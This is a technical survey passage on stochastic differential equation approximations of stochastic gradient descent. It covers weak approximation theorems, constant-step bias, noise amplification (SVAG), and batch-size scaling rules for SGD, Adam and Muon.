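With constant steps, the averaged iterates also converge, but possibly to the wrong point. With fresh independent samples and a fixed η, the SGD iterates form a Markov chain whose transition rule never changes. *A Statistical Online Inference Approach in Averaged Stochastic Approximation* (Xie and Zhang, 2022) uses this structure to prove a functional central limit theorem for constant-step averages and to build random-scaling intervals. *Functional Central Limit Theorem and Strong Law of Large Numbers* (Lovas and Rásonyi, 2023) proves a functional central limit theorem for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant of SGD that adds artificial Gaussian noise at each step. The theorem allows dependent data, for which the iterates alone no longer form a Markov chain.

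In these theorems η stays fixed while n goes to infinity, whereas in the previous section η went to zero over a fixed span of training time. The Brownian limit describes the sum of x_k − μ_η, where μ_η is the mean of the stationary distribution at learning rate η. For a quadratic loss with mean-zero noise, μ_η equals x* and the telescoping argument is exact. If the noise is also independent of the parameters, the limit is again A⁻¹Σ^{1/2}W at every stable learning rate.

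For other losses, μ_η and x* generally differ by an amount of order η, as in the one-dimensional estimate of the previous section. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) shows that the gap is also of order η for data with memory, and that the averaged iterate equals x* plus a fixed vector times η, up to smaller terms. *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize* (2024) also centres its central limit theorem at the stationary mean and analyses the bias separately.

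The confidence interval shrinks as the run gets longer, but the bias stays the same. In the previous section's example, with η = 0.01 and unit curvature and noise variance, the bias is −0.0025 and the standard deviation of the average is about 1/√n. After 10,000 steps, the bias is a quarter of a standard deviation in size and has little effect. After 160,000 steps, it is one standard deviation, and an interval of ±1.96 standard deviations contains x* with probability 0.83 instead of 0.95. After a million steps, that probability is 0.29, although the interval still contains μ_η with probability 0.95.

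A user who knows the run length n in advance can choose η much smaller than 1/√n, which makes the bias negligible, and much larger than 1/n, which leaves enough time for the effect of the starting point to fade. Step sizes n^{−α} with α between ½ and 1 meet both requirements, and the range of α is the same as for decreasing steps. Alternatively, one can run SGD at both η and 2η and subtract the second average from twice the first. This cancels the part of the bias proportional to η, but if the runs are independent and equally long, the result has about five times the variance of a single average.

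## What is proved about the stochastic differential equation model

Continuous-time analyses of SGD rarely treat gradient flow and the small deviation U separately. They usually put the gradient and the noise into one equation,

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (ηΣ(X))^{1/2} dW,

where time again runs as t = kη and Σ(X) is the noise covariance at the current state. Many papers cite the central limit theorem as the reason why this SDE describes SGD. The theorems that do support the equation use a different argument, and they bound an error at each learning rate instead of identifying a limit.

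### The informal argument

The usual derivation starts from the Euler–Maruyama method, which simulates an SDE by holding its coefficients fixed over each short time step. With time step η, the method turns the equation above into

X_{k+1} = X_k − η∇L(X_k) + ηΣ(X_k)^{1/2} Z_k,

where the Z_k are independent standard normal vectors. One factor √η in the noise comes from the coefficient and the other from the Brownian increment. SGD has the same form, with −ξ_k in place of Σ(X_k)^{1/2} Z_k, and the two noise terms have the same mean and covariance. The argument therefore needs two premises: the gradient noise is Gaussian, so that SGD coincides with the scheme, and the time step is small, so that the scheme stays close to the SDE.

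Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, state both premises as assumptions. They also assume that the noise covariance is constant and the loss is quadratic near a minimum, which reduces the SDE to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. In their view, all four assumptions often fail early in training but hold approximately once SGD is near a local minimum.

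The assumption that gradient noise is Gaussian relies on applying the ordinary central limit theorem to a batch. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), this requires a large batch, a much larger data set and per-example gradients without heavy tails. The paper plots the gradient of one randomly chosen weight in an output layer, and the distribution has two peaks over single examples but one peak and a slight skew over batches. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) notes that real training does not exactly meet the theorem's conditions, because passing through the data without replacement makes samples dependent and the variance may not be finite. *Physics-Guided Policy Optimization with Self-Distillation* (2026) still uses the argument, deriving its SDE from large batches and the Euler–Maruyama scheme.

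### Why the equation is not a limit

The Euler–Maruyama method provably converges to the solution of a fixed SDE as the time step shrinks. In the SGD model, however, the learning rate η is both the time step and a factor in the noise coefficient, so shrinking the step also changes the equation. As η tends to zero, the noise term vanishes, and both the SDE's solution and SGD tend to gradient flow. The model is therefore a family of SDEs, one for each learning rate, and none with a nonzero noise term is the limit of SGD.

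*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* credits Yaida with the objection that most derivations send the time step to zero while keeping √η finite. One can answer this either by keeping SGD as it is and bounding its distance from an SDE that changes with η, or by changing the algorithm so that its noise does not vanish in the limit.

### Weak approximation

In the 2019 paper on stochastic modified equations, Li and colleagues take the first course. They call the SDE a weak approximation of order α if, for every time span T and every suitable test function g, there is a constant C such that

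|E g(x_k) − E g(X(kη))| ≤ Cη^α for every step k up to T/η.

The constant may depend on g, T, the number of parameters and the smoothness of the loss, but not on η. The test functions must have α + 1 continuous derivatives and grow no faster than a polynomial. They include all polynomials, so the bound covers means and variances, which weak convergence alone does not. But the definition compares the two processes at each time separately, so it does not cover the highest loss during a run. Because g must be smooth, it also does not directly bound the probability of an event.

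A strong approximation instead bounds the typical distance between x_k and X(kη) in the same run. This requires linking the sampled examples to the Brownian motion, whereas the weak definition allows them to be independent. Fontaine and co-authors proved a strong approximation result in 2021 by coupling the two processes.

The proof of weak approximation compares the first few moments of a single step. Up to terms of order η³, they are as follows.

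| Moments of one step from x | SGD | SDE over a time η |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −η∇L | −η∇L + ½η²∇²L∇L |
| Second moments | η²(∇L∇Lᵀ + Σ) | η²(∇L∇Lᵀ + Σ) |
| Third moments | order η³ | order η³ |

The means differ because the gradient changes while the SDE moves, whereas SGD uses the gradient at the start for the whole step.

The one-step comparison extends to a whole run through a hybrid process in which SGD makes the first l steps and the SDE covers the remaining time. This process is pure SGD when l = T/η and the pure SDE when l = 0. Reducing l by one replaces SGD with the SDE for step l and changes nothing else. Let u(x) be the expected value of g at the end of the run if the SDE starts from x just after that step. The change in the final expectation is the difference between the mean of u after an SGD step and its mean after an SDE step from the same point. A Taylor expansion of u expresses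 this difference in terms of the moments in the table. If each such difference is at most of order η^{α+1}, the T/η replacements together contribute an error of at most order η^α.

Jarl Lindeberg proved the central limit theorem in a similar way, by replacing one term at a time. *Degenerate Stochastic Delay Modified Equation* (Zhang, Tian and Ding, 2026) explicitly uses Lindeberg's principle to obtain an order-1 result for a variant of SGD that reduces its noise with gradients computed at stored, earlier parameters. The approximating SDE has a delay because its coefficients depend on past parameter values.

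The argument also bounds the error from each premise of the informal derivation. Replacing the gradient noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance changes only the third and higher moments, which gives an error of order η³ per step and η² per run. If the noise is symmetric, the third moments also agree and the error per run falls to order η³. Replacing discrete steps with continuous time gives an error of order η² per step and η per run. So when η is small, the Gaussian premise, which most of the informal discussion concerns, contributes the smaller error, and the theorem holds even for a batch size of one.

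### The order-1 and order-2 equations

For the usual SDE, Li and colleagues obtain order 1. They assume that the gradient of each example's loss is Lipschitz, with a constant that may vary between examples but has finite moments of every order, and that the derivatives of L up to the third grow at most polynomially. With one more derivative and a Lipschitz condition on ∇|∇L|², they obtain order 2 for a corrected equation:

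dX = −∇(L(X) + (η/4)|∇L(X)|²) dt + (ηΣ(X))^{1/2} dW.

The extra drift is −½η∇²L∇L, which cancels the discrepancy between the means in the table. For a quadratic loss with curvature a, it raises the decay rate from a to a(1 + ηa/2). This matches SGD more closely, because each SGD step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa, a factor slightly less than e^{−ηa}.

Li and colleagues checked both rates on a quadratic loss with Gaussian data, averaging a million SGD runs up to time 2. The error in the expected loss fell in proportion to η for the usual equation and to η² for the corrected one.

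One step of the proof requires a smooth noise coefficient, but the symmetric square root of Σ can have a kink where the noise vanishes. If Σ(x) = x², for example, the root is |x|. Li and colleagues smooth the root over a distance ε and then let ε shrink. This argument needs bounds on the smoothed root's derivatives that do not depend on ε, but the second derivative of a smoothed |x| is of order 1/ε. Any matrix σ with σσᵀ = Σ can replace the symmetric root, because the law of the solution depends only on Σ. With n training examples and a batch size of one, σ can be the matrix whose columns are the n per-example gradient errors divided by √n. This matrix avoids the kink because it is as smooth as the gradients.

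The global Lipschitz condition is harder to justify for neural networks. Li and colleagues suggest altering the loss far from the region that the iterates visit, which works if the iterates stay bounded. *On the Interaction of Batch Noise, Adaptivity, and Compression, under (L0,L1)-Smoothness* (2025) calls the assumptions very strong but attributes them mainly to the available proof techniques, and holds that an SDE can be useful without the guarantee the theorems provide. That is a reasonable working attitude, but when the assumptions don't hold, the evidence for the SDE has to come from experiments at the learning rates in use.

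### Keeping the noise in the limit

The alternative is to amplify the noise as η shrinks. Lanconelli and Lauria do this in the chain described earlier, which replaces the noise term ηξ_k with √(ηh) ξ_k and holds the reference learning rate h fixed. This makes the noise √(h/η) times larger than in SGD with learning rate η. If h = 0.01, this factor is 1 at η = 0.01, 10 at η = 0.0001 and 100 at η = 0.000001. This growth keeps the noise variance per unit of time at hΣ, which is why the chain has a diffusion limit.

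Any algorithm whose noise per step is of order √η behaves in the same way, including stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds artificial noise of that size. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) contrasts the limiting equation of Langevin dynamics, which does not contain the learning rate, with the SGD model, whose noise term has a factor √η. The gradient noise in Langevin dynamics is only of order η per step, so only the artificial noise remains in the limit.

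Lanconelli and Lauria take their limit theorem from a 1990 paper by Daniel Nelson on models of financial volatility. The scaling is natural there because a shorter time step means observing the same price more often, which should not change its variance per day. In SGD, however, reducing the learning rate makes the training run itself less noisy.

Unlike weak approximation, an amplified limit concerns whole paths, so it also covers maxima and other continuous functions of the path. But an error bound for SGD itself, the case η = h, requires a result with a rate, such as that of Li and colleagues.

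### Gradient flow is also accurate to order 1

Ankirchner and Perko (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Gradient flow, which has no noise, is also a weak approximation of order 1, and so is the SDE with any other smooth noise coefficient that has bounded derivatives.

In the proof above, order 1 allows an error of order η² when one step is replaced. The whole second moment of a step is of that size, so a model can get the noise covariance wrong, or omit it, and still achieve the same rate. The order-1 theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the SDE to gradient flow.

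To separate the models, Ankirchner and Perko calculate the part of the error that is proportional to η. Suppose a model has the correct gradient and noise covariance ηD(x) per unit of time. The choice D = 0 gives gradient flow, D = Σ the usual SDE, and D = Σ(x*) an SDE with constant noise. For a constant learning rate,

E g(x_{T/η}) − E g(X(T)) = η ∫₀ᵀ [φ + ½ trace(∇²v(Σ − D))] dt + order η²,

where the integrand follows the gradient flow. The function v gives the final value of g if gradient flow runs from a given point for the remaining time. The term φ is the cost of replacing finite steps by continuous time and is the same for all three models. Perko (2025), in *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization*, extends the formula to models with a corrected drift, where the error measures how far the drift and noise differ from those of the order-2 equation.

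The one-weight model of the earlier sections makes the formula concrete. Let the weight start at distance 1 from its target, let the label noise have variance s², and let g be the squared distance to the target, which is twice the excess loss. With batch size b, the difference between SGD and each model is, to leading order:

- for the usual SDE, −ηTe^{−2T};
- for the SDE with constant noise, ηTe^{−2T}(2/b − 1);
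- for gradient flow, the same as for constant noise plus ηs²(1 − e^{−2T})/(2b).

With no label noise and batch size b = 1, the usual SDE overestimates the squared distance by as much as gradient flow underestimates it. At b = 2, the SDE with constant noise has no error of order η, whatever the label noise. More generally, for Gaussian inputs and any batch size above one, Ankirchner and Perko find that constant noise gives a smaller error in the expected loss than state-dependent noise.

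This advantage comes from two errors that cancel. Continuous time makes the weight approach its target slightly too slowly, which raises the predicted loss. Constant noise omits the extra gradient noise far from the target, which lowers the predicted loss. State-dependent noise removes the second error, so nothing offsets the first. The relative size of the two errors depends on the kurtosis of the inputs, because rare large inputs make the noise depend more strongly on the weight. For exponentially distributed inputs, whose kurtosis is 9, state-dependent noise is more accurate for batch sizes below 4 and constant noise for batch sizes above 4.

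For large enough batches, gradient flow has the smallest error of the three. With standard normal inputs, label noise of variance 1 and a run of length 0.5, the threshold is a batch size of 2.9. It rises to 8.7 for a run of length 2, and to 87.9 for a run of length 0.5 that starts at distance 0.1 from the target, where the weight mostly fluctuates. Ankirchner and Perko confirmed the rankings with at least 100 million simulated SGD runs per estimate. In these simulations, the order-2 equation was the most accurate at every batch size tested.

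### What the noise term describes

The natural reply to the objection is that the noise term describes fluctuations, while the expected loss early in training depends mostly on the descent. Variance is a more direct test, but it is itself of order η, so an order-1 bound allows an error as large as the variance. The next table gives exact values for the one-weight model with η = 0.01, batch size 1, label noise of variance 1 and an initial distance of 1.

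| Model | Mean squared distance, t = 1 | Variance, t = 1 | Mean squared distance, t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.1411 | 0.00714 | 0.00512 |
| Gradient flow | 0.1353 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| SDE, constant noise | 0.1397 | 0.00432 | 0.00505 |
| SDE, state-dependent noise | 0.1424 | 0.00709 | 0.00510 |
| Order-2 SDE | 0.1410 | 0.00704 | 0.00507 |

At t = 1, the two order-1 SDEs are about equally accurate for the mean squared distance, but the one with constant noise underestimates the variance by 40 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for the one with state-dependent noise. By t = 5, the weight is fluctuating around its target, and gradient flow predicts a squared distance about 100 times too small, while all three SDEs are within 2 percent of the correct value.

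So the reply holds, but the order-1 theorem is not enough to justify it. The fluctuation limit is enough, because the deviation of SGD from gradient flow, divided by √η, has the same Gaussian limit as the deviation of the SDE with covariance Σ, and a model with a different covariance along the path generally has a different limit. The order-2 theorem also requires the right covariance, since the second moments of a step must match at that order.

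The noise term also leads to a practical rule that gradient flow cannot express. Since Σ is inversely proportional to the batch size, the learning rate and batch size enter the SDE only through their ratio. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) concludes that runs with the same ratio have the same dynamics as long as the discretisation is accurate. For a quadratic loss with unit curvature and per-example noise of variance 1, the SDE predicts a stationary variance of 0.005 when the ratio is 0.01. The exact value is 0.00503 for η = 0.01 and a batch of 1, and 0.00595 for η = 0.32 and a batch of 32, so the prediction is accurate for the first run but about a sixth too low for the second.

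The order-2 equation can describe the fluctuations less accurately than the usual SDE. For the same quadratic loss with η = 0.1 and a batch size of 1, the exact stationary variance is 0.0526. The usual SDE gives 0.05 and the order-2 equation gives 0.0476, which is about twice as far off. The drift correction speeds up the return to the minimum, which improves the predicted descent but narrows the stationary distribution. Both errors are of order η², so they are consistent with the order-2 theorem.

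### Noise that vanishes at a perfect fit

*Stochastic Differential Equations Models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, 2024) studies linear regression and sets three requirements for an SDE model. The drift should equal the negative gradient, and the noise should have the same covariance as the gradient noise and span the same directions. An exact match of the covariance already implies the same span, so the third requirement matters when a model replaces the covariance Σ with something simpler. Such a replacement often destroys structure in the covariance of real gradient noise.

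In least squares, the gradient for one example is the prediction error times the input vector. With n examples and d > n parameters, SGD can therefore move only within the space that the n inputs span. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien keep this restriction in their SDE by using n Brownian motions, one per example, and multiplying them by the matrix of per-example gradient errors described above. If a model used noise of equal strength in all directions, the parameters would also diffuse along the d − n or more directions in which the loss is flat, where no gradient would pull them back and their variance would grow in proportion to time.

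The size of the noise matters as well as its direction. When some parameter vector fits every example exactly, all the prediction errors vanish there, and so does the noise. In the simplest case, the distance D of each coordinate from such a solution follows a geometric Brownian motion,

dD = −D dt + √η D dW,

which has the solution D(t) = D(0) exp(−(1 + η/2)t + √η W(t)). Since W(t) grows more slowly than t, D tends to zero in every run, with probability one, at a constant learning rate. For data with more parameters than examples, Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien prove that the SDE converges almost surely to the perfect fit nearest to the starting point, provided that η is below 1/(3K), where K bounds the squared length of the inputs. The mean squared distance shrinks at least as fast as e^{−μ(2−Kη)t}, where μ is the smallest non-zero curvature. If no perfect fit exists, the noise never dies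 out and the SDE settles into a stationary distribution instead.

An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model with positive constant noise does not capture this difference. In the one-weight model with perfect labels, with η = 0.01 and an initial distance of 1, freezing the noise variance at its starting value of 2 gives a mean squared distance of about 0.01 at t = 5 and at all later times. The exact value for SGD at t = 5 is 0.00005, about 200 times smaller, and it continues to fall. The frozen model is still a weak approximation of order 1, because an error of 0.01 is no larger than η.

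### Infinitely many parameters

*Stochastic Modified Equations for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Infinite-Dimensional Hilbert Spaces* (Cerrai, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the SDE model to scientific problems where the unknown is a function with infinitely many coordinates, such as an image to be reconstructed from measurements. Many spaces of functions are Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can be infinite-dimensional.

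The first difficulty is that independent standard Brownian motions in infinitely many directions have infinite total variance, so together they do not form a random path in the space. The noise coefficient must make the total variance finite, which is possible when the gradient noise has a finite mean squared length. Cerrai and colleagues build the coefficient from the gradient errors of the individual samples, which extends the per-example matrix to infinitely many samples and parameters. This coefficient is Lipschitz whenever the sample gradients are Lipschitz with constants whose mean square is finite. If the gradients also satisfy a growth condition, the SDE has exactly one solution.

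By the paper's error theorem, SGD and the Euler–Maruyama discretisation of the SDE at the same step size differ by order η² for smooth test functions. This difference comes from replacing the gradient noise by Gaussian noise in the calculation above. The theorem does not establish order η² for the continuous SDE, although the paper's abstract and conclusion claim it. In the paper's experiment with a quadratic loss, the difference between SGD and the exact SDE is of order η, as in finitely many dimensions. The constant in the theorem also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

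In the quadratic experiment, each coordinate of a random data sample takes only two values and is strongly skewed, and the variance of the i-th coordinate falls as 1/i². A fixed matrix mixes these coordinates to produce the gradient noise. Cerrai and colleagues averaged five million runs with between 5 and 30 coordinates, and the difference from the discretised SDE fell as η² in every case. They found the same rate when reconstructing functions from local measurements, with up to 64 coordinates. The theorem doesn't cover that problem, because it assumes a uniform bound on the third moment of the noise, and the problem's gradient noise grows without limit as the estimate moves away from the true function.

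## Testing the model at the learning rates used in practice

The weak approximation theorems bound the error of the SDE by a constant times η, but nobody knows the constant for a neural network. At any single learning rate, the error could be large and still satisfy the bound, so only experiments can show whether the SDE describes an image classifier trained at η = 0.8.

A direct comparison takes a lot of computation, because the Euler–Maruyama method needs the full gradient and the noise covariance at every step. The CIFAR-10 image data set has 50,000 training examples, so one full gradient takes as much computation as 400 gradients on batches of 125. The noise covariance matrix of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries. A program can avoid storing this matrix by summing the per-example gradient errors with independent normal weights, but it must still process the whole data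 set at each step. The time step must also be much shorter than η, or the simulation follows the discrete scheme instead of the SDE.

### Two sources of error

Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, separate the two premises of the informal derivation. Let x̂_k be the iterates of SGD after Gaussian noise with the same covariance has replaced the gradient noise. For any test function g,

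E g(X(kη)) − E g(x_k) = [E g(X(kη)) − E g(x̂_k)] + [E g(x̂_k) − E g(x_k)].

The first bracket is the discretisation error, and the second is the effect of non-Gaussian noise. Both algorithms in the second bracket take steps of size η, so an experiment can measure this effect at the learning rate in question.

Li and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 125 and a learning rate of 0.8, which they cut tenfold late in training. SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4 percent, the version with Gaussian noise 89.3 percent, and full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, 75.5 percent. With a batch size of 500 and a learning rate of 3.2, the two noisy methods reached 82.3 and 82.5 percent. With VGG16, an older image network, they reached 86.8 and 86.5 percent, compared with 80.9 percent without noise. In these runs the noise added 6 to 14 points of accuracy, while its shape beyond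 the covariance made almost no difference. The comparison provides no evidence about the first bracket.

### Amplifying the noise while shrinking the steps

Lowering η in ordinary SGD does not reveal the discretisation error, because it also weakens the noise and so changes the SDE. Li and colleagues designed Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG) to shorten the steps while leaving the SDE unchanged. For a whole number l, SVAG takes steps of size η/l and combines the gradients g¹ and g² of two independent batches:

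½(1 + √(2l − 1)) g¹ + ½(1 − √(2l − 1)) g².

The weights add up to 1, so the mean is still the true gradient. Their squares add up to l, so the noise covariance is lΣ. With l = 1 the weights are 1 and 0, which is ordinary SGD. With l = 32 they are about 4.5 and −3.5, so the two batches' contributions to the mean largely cancel, but their errors do not.

A run of length T takes lT/η steps, and each step adds noise with covariance (η/l)² × lΣ = η²Σ/l. The total is

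(lT/η) × η²Σ/l = ηTΣ

for every l. A single noise jump has a typical size proportional to η/√l, which tends to zero. These are the conditions of the functional central limit theorem: the accumulated variance stays fixed while each contribution becomes negligible. The individual errors need not become Gaussian. For large l each one is close to √(l/2) times the difference between two batch errors, and the Gaussian limit comes from adding up many of them.

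SVAG thus implements the amplified limit of Lanconelli and Lauria with real batches, keeping the reference learning rate at the value used in training. Li and colleagues prove that, for fixed η and T, the expectations of test functions under SVAG and under the SDE differ by at most a constant times 1/l. A simple check is the quadratic loss x²/2 with noise of variance 1, for which the stationary variance of SVAG is η/(2 − η/l), or 0.5/(2 − 0.5/l) at η = 0.5.

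| l | Stationary variance |
|---|---|
| 1 (SGD) | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.267 |
| 8 | 0.258 |
| 32 | 0.252 |
| SDE | 0.250 |

The SDE is a good model of the original run if the results of SVAG barely change as l grows, but not if they converge to different values. SVAG takes about 2l times as much computation as SGD, so it is practical only if a small l suffices.

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) uses the same kind of limit to model training near a minimum, with a noise covariance proportional to 1/η.

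### Results on image classifiers

Li and colleagues ran SVAG with l up to 32 and compared its validation accuracy with that of SGD throughout training. For a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.8, the SVAG curves converged quickly and stayed close to the SGD curve. They found similar agreement for VGG16, with and without normalisation layers, and for cyclical and cosine learning-rate schedules.

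The SDE failed in other settings. With the batch size raised to 1,024 and the learning rate to 6.4, SVAG converged to a different accuracy curve from SGD. A batch size of 1,024 also caused a mismatch on a data set of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the SDE failed even at a batch size of 128 for the two networks that used group normalisation, a layer that rescales groups of internal signals. The accuracy of these networks improved as l grew, so SGD was less accurate than its continuous-time model.

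These tests date from 2021 and cover small image data sets. They rely mainly on accuracy, which is not a smooth function of the parameters, so the theorem does not cover it. Two algorithms can reach the same accuracy with quite different parameters. Later work has extended the tests to adaptive optimisers and language models.

### The linear scaling rule

Large batches let many processors share the work of each step. When practitioners multiply the batch size B by κ, they commonly multiply the learning rate by κ too and keep the number of passes through the data the same. The SDE explains this linear scaling rule. As the previous section noted, the learning rate and batch size enter the equation only through their ratio, which the rule keeps fixed. The run takes 1/κ as many steps, each κ times longer, so the training time kη is also unchanged.

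Matching the noise accumulated over the whole run gives the linear rule, with a factor of κ. An earlier argument suggested √κ, which follows from matching the noise of a single step, whose covariance is proportional to η²/B. Matching a single step doesn't account for the smaller number of steps in a run with larger steps.

The rule must eventually fail, because it keeps enlarging the steps. Li and colleagues derive a limit for networks with normalisation layers, which cancel changes in the overall scale of the weights that feed them. If the loss does not change when all weights grow by the same factor, the gradient of every batch is perpendicular to the weight vector x. Suppose that training also uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a factor 1 − ηλ at each step. By Pythagoras' theorem,

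|x_{k+1}|² = (1 − ηλ)²|x_k|² + η²|g_k|².

Once training reaches a statistical equilibrium, let R be the mean of |x|², G the mean squared length of the true gradient and N the mean trace of the noise covariance. Then

SGD: (2 − ηλ)λR = η(G + N)
SDE: 2λR = ηN.

The SDE's equation has no G term because the squared length of the drift over a short time δ is of order δ², which disappears in continuous time. The product ηλ is tiny in practice (0.0004 in many of these experiments), so the two equations are compatible only if G is small compared with N. For R, G and N under SGD each to stay within a factor √2 of the SDE's values, G must be no larger than N under SGD.

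The same equations limit the linear scaling rule. Raising the batch size shrinks N but leaves G roughly where it was. If R, G and the rescaled noise are to stay within a factor C of their original values, κ can be at most

C²(1 + N/G),

with N and G measured in the original run. Suppose N is nine times G at a batch size of 128. With C² = 2, the rule cannot preserve all three quantities once κ exceeds 20, a batch size of 2,560.

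This lets practitioners predict the largest usable batch size from one small-batch run. Li and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Street View House Numbers, and counted the rule as broken when test error exceeded the best value by more than 20 percent of that value. The predicted limits were close to the observed ones. The proof shows only that the condition is necessary, and C² = 2 was chosen empirically, so the support for using the condition as a threshold for test error is experimental.

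The order-2 SDE contains the missing term ηG, so it describes the weight norm better. It may still not help explain how well the networks perform. When the batch grew too large, SGD's accuracy fell while that of the usual SDE stayed high.

### A scaling rule without a Brownian limit

If the same SDE accurately describes the runs at both batch sizes, the linear scaling rule works. The converse is false, as Li and colleagues show with a one-parameter example. Suppose the gradient of each training example is a Poisson random number with mean 1, whatever the value of the parameter. The run processes T examples in batches of B, starts at zero and uses a learning rate of Bη. Each step subtracts Bη times the batch average, which is η times the sum over the batch. After T/B steps the parameter is

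−η × (a Poisson number with mean T),

whatever the batch size, so the rule holds exactly. The SDE predicts −η(T + W(T)), which has the same mean and variance but a different distribution. After four examples, the SDE gives the parameter a probability of 0.023 of having risen, which is impossible under SGD.

A batch must contain at least one example, but a Poisson number with mean 1 is the sum of m independent Poisson numbers with mean 1/m, so one can imagine a batch of 1/m of an example. Applying the linear rule to such batches makes the steps more frequent without making the jumps smaller. Most steps add nothing, and about one in m moves the parameter by η. The limit is a Poisson process, one of the Lévy processes, which have independent, stationary increments and can jump. The variances converge correctly, but the Lindeberg condition fails, as it did for the compensated Poisson process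 earlier.

SVAG avoids this problem because its total third moment vanishes like 1/l, since each step contributes an amount of order 1/l². Under the linear rule, each step contributes an amount of order 1/m, so m steps add up to a fixed amount. In the example, the Poisson shape matters at T = 4, but at T = 10,000 the skewness is only 0.01 and the Gaussian prediction is accurate. The example therefore disproves the claim that a working scaling rule confirms the SDE, but it gives little reason to expect visible jumps in long runs with well-behaved noise.

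### Adaptive optimisers and the square-root rule

Most language models are trained with Adam or a related method instead of SGD. RMSprop, a simpler method in the same family, keeps a running average v of the square of each coordinate's gradient g and moves the parameter by −ηg/(√v + ε), where ε prevents division by zero. Adam also replaces the g in the numerator with a running average of recent gradients. Two coefficients, β₁ for the gradients and β₂ for their squares, set how slowly older values lose weight in these averages.

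*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives the scaling rule from a constant gradient with noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. If the noise is much larger than the gradient, √v is close to σ and one step is roughly −(η/σ)g. After k steps, the parameter has moved by −(kη/σ)∇L on average, with variance kη². To keep this mean and variance fixed, η must be proportional to 1/σ and k to 1/η². Since σ falls as 1/√B, the learning rate should grow as √B. The number of steps then falls as 1/B, which keeps the number of examples fixed.

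The full theorem covers general smooth losses and includes the running averages in the SDE's state. One step of Adam corresponds to a time of η² instead of η, and the order-1 error is at most a constant times η². The noise must grow like 1/η as the learning rate falls, so this is again an amplified limit. Malladi and colleagues also prove that the constant-gradient model has no SDE approximation when the gradient is much larger than the noise.

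Their rule multiplies η by √κ, divides ε by √κ and multiplies both 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by κ, so that the averages cover the same number of examples. For κ = 16, the learning rate quadruples and β₂ = 0.999 becomes 0.984. The common value β₁ = 0.9 would become −0.6, so the rule cannot be applied as written to such a large change. Raising β₁ to the power κ instead gives 0.19 and agrees with the rule for small changes.

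In experiments with image networks on CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 256 to 8,192 under this rule changed test accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. In larger experiments, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on ImageNet, and perplexity changed by at most 0.5 for two language models, RoBERTa-large and a 12-layer GPT. Malladi and colleagues also adapted SVAG to Adam. For a 50-layer residual network, the noise level, gradient norm and accuracy stayed close to those of the original run for amplification factors up to 8.

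### Sign-based updates explain the change of exponent

Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, start from SignSGD, which moves each parameter by exactly η against the sign of its gradient estimate. If the noise in a coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, their order-1 SDE for that coordinate is

dX = −e dt + √(η(1 − e²)) dW, with e = erf(∇L/(σ√2)),

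where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1, and ∇L is that coordinate of the gradient. When the gradient is large compared with the noise, e is close to ±1, and the parameter moves at constant speed with almost no randomness. When it is small, the drift is approximately −√(2/π)∇L/σ. Noise therefore slows the descent, which it does not do in SGD. Near a quadratic minimum, doubling σ doubles the stationary loss of SignSGD but quadruples that of SGD. The linear formula for the drift is only rough at the boundary that Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues choose for this phase, where it is a third too large.

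The two regimes require different scaling rules. In the noisy regime, the expected movement of one step is proportional to η√B. The number of steps in a run over a fixed number of examples is proportional to 1/B, so η must grow as √B to preserve the total movement. In the regime with little noise, each step moves the parameter by η whatever the batch size, so η must grow as B.

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues argue that the earlier SDEs for Adam and RMSprop are accurate mainly near minima, where the gradient is small, and that the square-root rule may not hold throughout training. In simulations on small networks, their own equations tracked the optimisers more closely. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) describes a family of scalings between the learning rate, memory and noise. One end of the family reproduces the square-root rule, while the other keeps the squared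 true gradient in the running average.

### Language models and Muon

AdamW adds weight decay to Adam by shrinking the parameters by a factor 1 − ηλ at each step. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) extends the SDE rule to λ, which should also grow by √κ. The total decay over a run is proportional to kηλ, which stays the same because k, η and λ are multiplied by 1/κ, √κ and √κ. The printed rule multiplies the number of steps by κ, but the derivation requires dividing by κ. In the paper's tests on transformer language models, the best learning rate and weight decay carried over between batch sizes with this adjustment but not without it.

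Muon, a newer optimiser, keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix, writes it as UΛVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and replaces it with UVᵀ, so that every singular direction receives a step of the same length. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) derives an SDE for Muon and obtains a linear rule. This rule differs from Adam's because the two optimisers normalise different quantities. Adam divides by the noise of single batch gradients, which shrinks as 1/√B. Muon normalises the running average, whose noise does not depend on the batch size if the average always covers the same number of examples.

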